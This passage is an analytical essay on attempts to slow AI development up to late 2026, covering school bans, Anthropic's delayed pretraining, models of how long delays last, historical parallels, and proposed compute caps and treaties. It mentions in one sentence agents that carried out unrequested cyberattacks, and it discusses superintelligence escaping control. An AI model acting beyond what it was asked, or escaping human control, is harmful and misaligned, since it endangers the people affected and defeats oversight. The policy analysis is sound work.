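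Schools have tried bans twice. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. Education Week reported that in September 2026 the city banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. By early December these bans had lasted less than three months. Nobody has estimated how far they reduced pupils' use of AI, and schools can't easily control its use at home.

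Hollywood's writers got more lasting limits by contract. After a 148-day strike in 2023, studios agreed not to require writers to use AI and not to treat its output as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay. Writers may still use AI if the company agrees, so the contract mainly determines who decides whether it is used, much like the dockworkers' limits on automated cranes. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing psychotherapy, though licensed therapists may use them for administrative work. There is no published estimate of the delay caused by either measure. An estimate would depend on how many employers or patients would otherwise have chosen AI, which is hard to know while the tools keep improving.

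A few activists have also blockaded AI companies' offices. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat of violence. There is no evidence that the incident delayed any research.

### The turn towards "pacing" in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP, the institute that also studied nuclear construction costs, later counted over 1,300 signatories. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta but no chief executives, according to DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*. The employees asked for the means to slow down later, so the letter could not have caused a delay directly.

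Amodei went further in September, calling for companies to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Another was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought even an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrived would greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on safety. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

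Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The worry is reasonable, since a slowdown could protect the leading companies from competitors. But incumbents have usually resisted technologies that threatened their income, whereas Anthropic earns its income from the technology it proposes to slow and loses sales when it postpones a model.

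In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

None of the proposals in Congress is law yet. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three of them in December 2026. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of that draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody slows it substantially. If they are right,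 most of the draft's measures would start too late to affect this milestone.

The courts could act sooner. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit has had no effect so far, though a lawsuit can have a large one, as when the Calvert Cliffs ruling stopped American nuclear licensing for 18 months.

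### How six weeks became two or three days

Anthropic's own delay is the only one of these efforts whose effect on dangerous AI anyone has modelled. The company kept its existing models on sale but put off pretraining its next one by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and its methods of alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend). It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

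The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, put the delay into its model. The result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports. The model works in a loop:

1. It multiplies the computing power used for training by the efficiency of the software to get "effective compute".
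2. Effective compute determines how much of a company's coding AI can do, and how good the AI's "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. Coding labour, human and artificial, combines with the computing power available for experiments to determine how many experiments the company can run. Multiplying this by research taste gives its research effort, R.
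4. Research effort improves the software's efficiency, S, according to dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R.
5. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop begins again.

In the fourth step, AI systems contribute to the research, but the equation has the same form as the earlier one for algorithms. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions. To measure a delay, they compare a milestone's dates with and without the delay.

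Lifland's modelling assumes that research and development continue during the six weeks. Pretraining is only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that in the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. While the new pretraining run is on hold, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and using them for research. It can also use better methods when the run starts.

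A simpler calculation shows what the model's answer implies. Suppose that progress continues at a fraction f of its normal speed during a delay of T days, and then returns to normal. The company ends up behind by

T × (1 − f)

| Speed of progress during the six weeks | Resulting delay (days) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 94% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 10.5 |
| 50% | 21 |
| 0% | 42 |

With a delay of two to three days, Anthropic would therefore keep about 93% to 95% of its normal speed, and the disagreement is about that percentage.

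Lifland believes the model slightly underestimates the delay. Moving 100 people away from capabilities work should slow research beyond the effect of the pretraining delay. Pretraining may also matter more than the model implies. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph showing how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration in that graph over the past year or so. If better pretraining caused much of the recent progress, losing six weeks of it could set a company back more than three days. The delay would approach the full six weeks only if the next big advance depended on the new AI model and nothing else could be done in the meantime.

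The delay could also be shorter than modelled. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the company's original schedule.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a mixed record, and it describes many of its parameters as intuitive guesses. An improved version in December 2025 moved the forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later. In August 2026 the forecasters changed their preferred method again, basing it on how much AI speeds up programmers instead of the length of task it can finish (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months later, a new estimate implied that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most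 aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the model's conclusions were fairly robust to simplification. It found that the dates depended most on assumptions about how quickly software improvements get harder to find (β) and how quickly AI takes over research tasks as it improves. Errors in these assumptions probably matter less for the estimated delay than for the dates, because they affect the forecasts with and without the delay in similar ways. It is therefore reasonable to trust the model's estimate that the delay is days rather than months, but not the exact number.

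The forecasters want to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This gives them some reason to show that small measures achieve little, but the same model gives larger estimates for other small measures.

### Why a 14-day wait could buy more

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table gives approximate median delays from two sets of runs of the AI Futures Project's model, one by Lifland and one by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

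| Measure | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | 2 months, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months, for 60–90 days | 126 days |

A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping to build the next one slightly later, and the lost time adds up. Postponing a single pretraining run causes only one such delay. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company that applied the wait only to occasional large upgrades, and used smaller ones immediately, would lose less time.

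Even the longer wait would be much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

No government has adopted either of two stronger proposals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The second proposal would allow them to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer the limit on computing power but would ideally combine the two, because the limit slows research immediately and the rule on older models has more effect later.

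### From one company to the whole world

By early December 2026, the attempts had produced these delays.

| Attempt | Who or what it held back | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Nobody, as far as anyone can tell | No published estimate, probably none |
| Chip export controls | Chinese developers | Probably some months |
| Data-centre opposition | Particular sites | No estimate for total capacity |
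| Italian order on ChatGPT | Users in Italy | 4 weeks, with easy ways around it |
| School bans of 2026 | Pupils in two cities | Under 3 months so far |
| Bills and the November lawsuit | Nobody yet | None |
| Anthropic's postponement | One company's next model | At least 6 weeks |
| The same postponement | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days, by the model |

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's figure of two or three days, because a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead in releasing a new model even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

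A delay to the leading company affects the most advanced AI anywhere only until a competitor catches up. If the leader loses d days and its lead over the next company is L days, the world's most advanced AI arrives later by

min(d, L)

If a company with a 60-day lead stopped for a year, it would delay the frontier by only 60 days, and a company that was not in the lead would not delay it at all.

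The same limit applies to countries. If every American company stopped for two years and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the worldwide delay would be about 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese progress would slow too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. That would lengthen the worldwide delay by an unknown amount. But Chinese companies might invest more in their own research if they could no longer rely on American progress.

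Forecasters think a long delay is unlikely, but they take the possibility seriously. Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing of any kind would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that can outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. Oscar combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's dates and found that the median arrival date became seven to nine months later. That calculation assumes a slowdown is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If governments act only after fast progress frightens them, they would have less time to cause a delay, but more reason to make it a long one.

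## Does the historical record apply to AI?

The only published estimate is that Anthropic's six-week postponement delayed dangerous AI by two or three days. Some writers cite the history of technology to argue that nobody will ever delay it much longer than that. Others cite the same history to argue that restraint works more often than people assume. But AI differs from earlier technologies in several ways, some of which help the people who want to slow it.

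### The argument that resistance will fail

The boldest version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, rely on three premises:

1. Once the preconditions for a technology exist, somebody soon invents it.
2. Nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute.
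3. AI that can do entire jobs without human help is such a technology.

They conclude that somebody will build it whatever anyone else decides, and that opponents can only postpone it.

Their evidence that invention happens quickly is mostly simultaneous discovery. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They cite nuclear weapons as evidence that prevention fails, along with America's controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They set nuclear power aside because coal and gas do the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

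Simultaneous discovery shows that stopping one inventor is useless, but it is poor evidence about organised resistance, since nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell. Some inventions also caught on long after they became possible. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas gives the example of mechanised sawmills, which the English neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

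Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Their conclusion would be equally true whether full automation arrived in 2030 or 2130, so it can't be used to estimate how long resistance could last.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* makes a different argument, based on how many people gain and how many lose. At most a few thousand people were active Luddites, in a country with as many as a million textile workers, and most other people wanted cheaper cloth. Similarly, AI may ruin the prospects of junior lawyers but lower everyone else's legal fees.

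Counting winners and losers can mislead, though. Indian banks had far more customers than clerks, but the clerks had a union and a veto, while each customer lost only a little convenience. Transformer also predicts that the technologies that save the most labour will face the most serious barriers, so its forecast is less certain than its title suggests.

### Replies to the inevitability argument

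In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that the Mechanize argument is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up never offered a decisive advantage. This resembles the hindsight problem with lists of general-purpose technologies. One of Drago's counterexamples is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on toys but never used for transport. A lack of draught animals might explain this, but handcarts would still have been useful.

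Drago also argues that governments have steered technology before by subsidising renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels. He hopes to do the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. The energy example is good evidence that people can speed up a substitute, but much weaker evidence that they can hold a technology back.

Another reply is that history often depends on individual decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a warning of incoming American missiles, and may have prevented a nuclear war. But one person has much less influence over a technology that many companies are developing at once. More relevantly, Jan Kulveit argues that humanity may get better at acting together and so become able to choose among technologies.

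Maas thinks the record of restraint is better than people at the time often expected. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes on his list are better evidence for limiting a technology's spread than for preventing its development, since the great powers still built the bomb. He also warns that AI lacks much of what helped in earlier cases. Restraint was easier when a project had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

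Some people who want strict limits on AI add that governments see AI more as they saw railways than as they saw CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Scientists agreed that CFCs were harmful, and manufacturers could develop replacements. Railways seemed essential for competing with other countries, as AI does now. Military defeat ended resistance to railways in Russia and China.

### Would friction slow AI anyway?

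Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy slowly even if nobody resists it. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people must learn new habits and organisations must change their structures and rules, and that better AI does little to speed this up. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a similar argument, that institutions would not adopt AI systems any faster if those systems could improve themselves.

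Adoption figures from 2026 vary widely. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the survey's results for all firms, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts them by firm size. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with data from the consultancy McKinsey and the payments company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

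| What the source counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All US firms (Census) | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| All US firms (Census) | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees (Census) | early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | published February 2026 | 69% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's worldwide survey | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

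FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. That matches Ramp's figure, which covers only Ramp customers. The Census survey is more representative, but Brown's *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (2026) points out that it counts a small landscaping company the same as a huge bank.

The two Census figures for all firms give a rough speed of diffusion. On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption, s / (1 − s), grow at a constant rate r if every firm eventually adopts. The odds rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in about 0.88 years, so:

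r = ln(0.326 / 0.209) / 0.88 ≈ 0.5 a year

At that rate, adoption would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 15 to 30 years for most earlier innovations. Two survey readings are weak evidence for a whole adoption curve, and the survey counts firms that barely use AI as adopters. But the readings suggest that AI is reaching firms unusually fast.

It is changing them much more slowly. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, and they expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well, although they predate the strongest models of 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* correctly objects that a gradual transformation can still differ in kind from earlier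 ones, but this is not evidence that the transformation is any faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about AI development. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if it reached that point. By late 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research considerably. AI companies already have the skills and equipment to use their newest models for research immediately. Friction may therefore protect many jobs for years but do little to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

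### Chips, rival states and threatened professionals

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips in large data centres, and few companies make those chips. This helps people who want to slow AI, since bans tend to work best on large, visible equipment. A ribbon loom, by contrast, was small enough for a weaver to hide in a cottage. The advantage is smaller once training is over, because a finished model is a file that thieves can copy.

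Competition between states mostly works against a slowdown. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect another country would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

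Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned whether countries have to race at all in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. A country gains nothing by winning if the AI it builds destroys it. A simple model shows when stopping alone would make sense. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1 to a country, that a rival's safe win is worth v to it, and that a catastrophe is worth 0. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is c. If one stops, the other can take more care, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Stopping alone is better when

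0.9v > (1 − c)(1 + v) / 2

| Value of a rival's safe win (v) | Risk from racing (c) above which stopping alone is better |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 84% |

A government that regards its rival's victory as almost as bad as a catastrophe will race even at enormous risk. An agreement that stops both sides is much easier to justify than stopping alone, because neither side has to let the other win. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore treats the race as a coordination problem.

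AI also threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers. As Transformer notes, they make up a larger share of the population than ever before, and they have far more influence over politics and the media than the Luddites had. Many work in licensed professions, which gives them some of the powers that guilds once had. They could plausibly slow the use of AI in their own fields for years, as Illinois has begun to do for psychotherapy. But they have little control over its development, just as India's bank clerks had no control over IBM's research.

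### Self-improvement, insiders and fear

AI that speeds up its own development leaves less time to organise resistance or bring a law into force. It also makes rules like Anthropic's 14-day wait more effective, but only if they are in place early. On balance, this difference from earlier technologies favours the developers.

People building a technology rarely ask for limits on it, but employees and some chief executives of AI companies did so in 2026. The closest precedent is the recombinant DNA pause. Support from developers helps because officials can hardly dismiss them as ignorant of the technology. But an AI company that stops alone loses customers to its competitors. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would go ahead without him.

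Most opponents of earlier technologies feared for their income, and employers could sometimes buy their consent, as they did with New York's printers and the Pacific dockworkers. People who fear a catastrophe from AI have no reason to settle for money. Fear of harm also lay behind the long national delays to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, so resistance driven by that fear is probably more persistent than resistance over income.

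But fear can fade, as it did among biologists within a few years of Asilomar. Experts also disagree more about AI than they eventually did about CFCs. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, an alarming 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

### Slowing use and capping development

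In most of the historical cases, guilds, unions or national governments stopped machines from being used in particular places while engineers elsewhere went on improving them. Limits on AI in schools, film studios or clinics are similar, and the record suggests some could last for decades.

A cap on development would stop anyone from building AI above a certain level of ability. Such a cap has few precedents, and none restricted a whole general-purpose technology for long. The recombinant DNA pause was short, and the longer halts, such as those on heritable gene editing and outdoor geoengineering tests, held back technologies that few people were in a hurry to use. Leading AI models, by contrast, earn their developers billions of dollars.

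Whether a cap is necessary depends on when the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives governments many later chances to intervene. This seems right for job losses or bad medical advice. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. A company could lose control of such a system while testing it or using it for research, before selling it, and limits on customers' use would not prevent that.

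### Why a short delay could matter

The twenty-year threshold for a durable delay suits a history of weavers or railways, where the question is how long people went without a technology. But many people who want to slow AI want more time to make it safe, and would welcome it once researchers know how to control it. A two-year delay could be enough for them if the research needed two more years.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence is two years away and that the date on which researchers solve the safety problem is random, with a constant chance of success each year. If they need τ years on average, the chance that they succeed within t years is

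1 − exp(−t / τ)

| Average time needed (τ) | No delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 49% | 63% | 74% | over 99% |
| 10 years | 18% | 26% | 33% | 89% |
| 50 years | 4% | 6% | 8% | 36% |

In this model, each extra year of delay raises the chance of success by less than the year before. If the problem is moderately hard, a two-year delay raises that chance by 15 to 25 percentage points, a large gain from a delay that would be barely noticeable in the history of steam power. If the problem is very hard, only a delay of decades helps much. A three-day delay adds almost nothing at any level of difficulty.

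The model assumes that researchers use every year equally well, which is unlikely. Early AI systems may be too weak to teach researchers much, as Amodei argued about those of 2023, so a delay just before the dangerous stage should be worth more, provided that companies use it for safety work. But it could be worth less than the table suggests if companies stockpile chips during the delay and then advance unusually fast when it ends.

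### What a cap lasting decades would need

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that need more than an agreed amount of computing power, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues published a more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence for "potentially decades", until it is safe to continue. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would be free to use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance.

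The limits depend on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would have prohibited it. Companies could keep using existing models.

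Governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and put them in monitored data centres. Outside those, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, a hidden cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and break the rule on approval, but about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the outright ban.

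Controlling chips would not be enough for a cap that lasts decades, because better algorithms need less computing power. If a model now needs m times the permitted amount, and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the model will fit under the cap after

ln m / ln a years

With a = 3, a model at four times the limit would become legal in about 15 months, and one at a thousand times the limit in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that progress would continue through data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power.

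Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That assumption would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before then.

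There may not be enough time to negotiate a treaty on AI. The START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Scher and colleagues, whose proposal is a later version of that draft, acknowledge that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist and propose reaching one in stages.

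An agreement would also have to outlast the governments that signed it. Railways reached Rome after a change of pope, and Merkel's government reversed Germany's nuclear policy twice in two years. A thirty-year cap would have to survive at least seven American presidential terms, and each government would be more tempted to cheat as chips and expertise spread.

Some safety researchers who also want an international agreement think a halt is the wrong goal. They would let AI advance slowly, for as long as people can control it, and use the stronger systems to help with safety research. They worry that a ban on AI research would also delay safety work, and report that agreements of this kind often broke down in their war games. MIRI's researchers reply that nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve, so governments should prepare for a long halt even if a shorter one turns out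 to be enough. The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI strong enough to solve the hardest safety problems would already be too dangerous to use.
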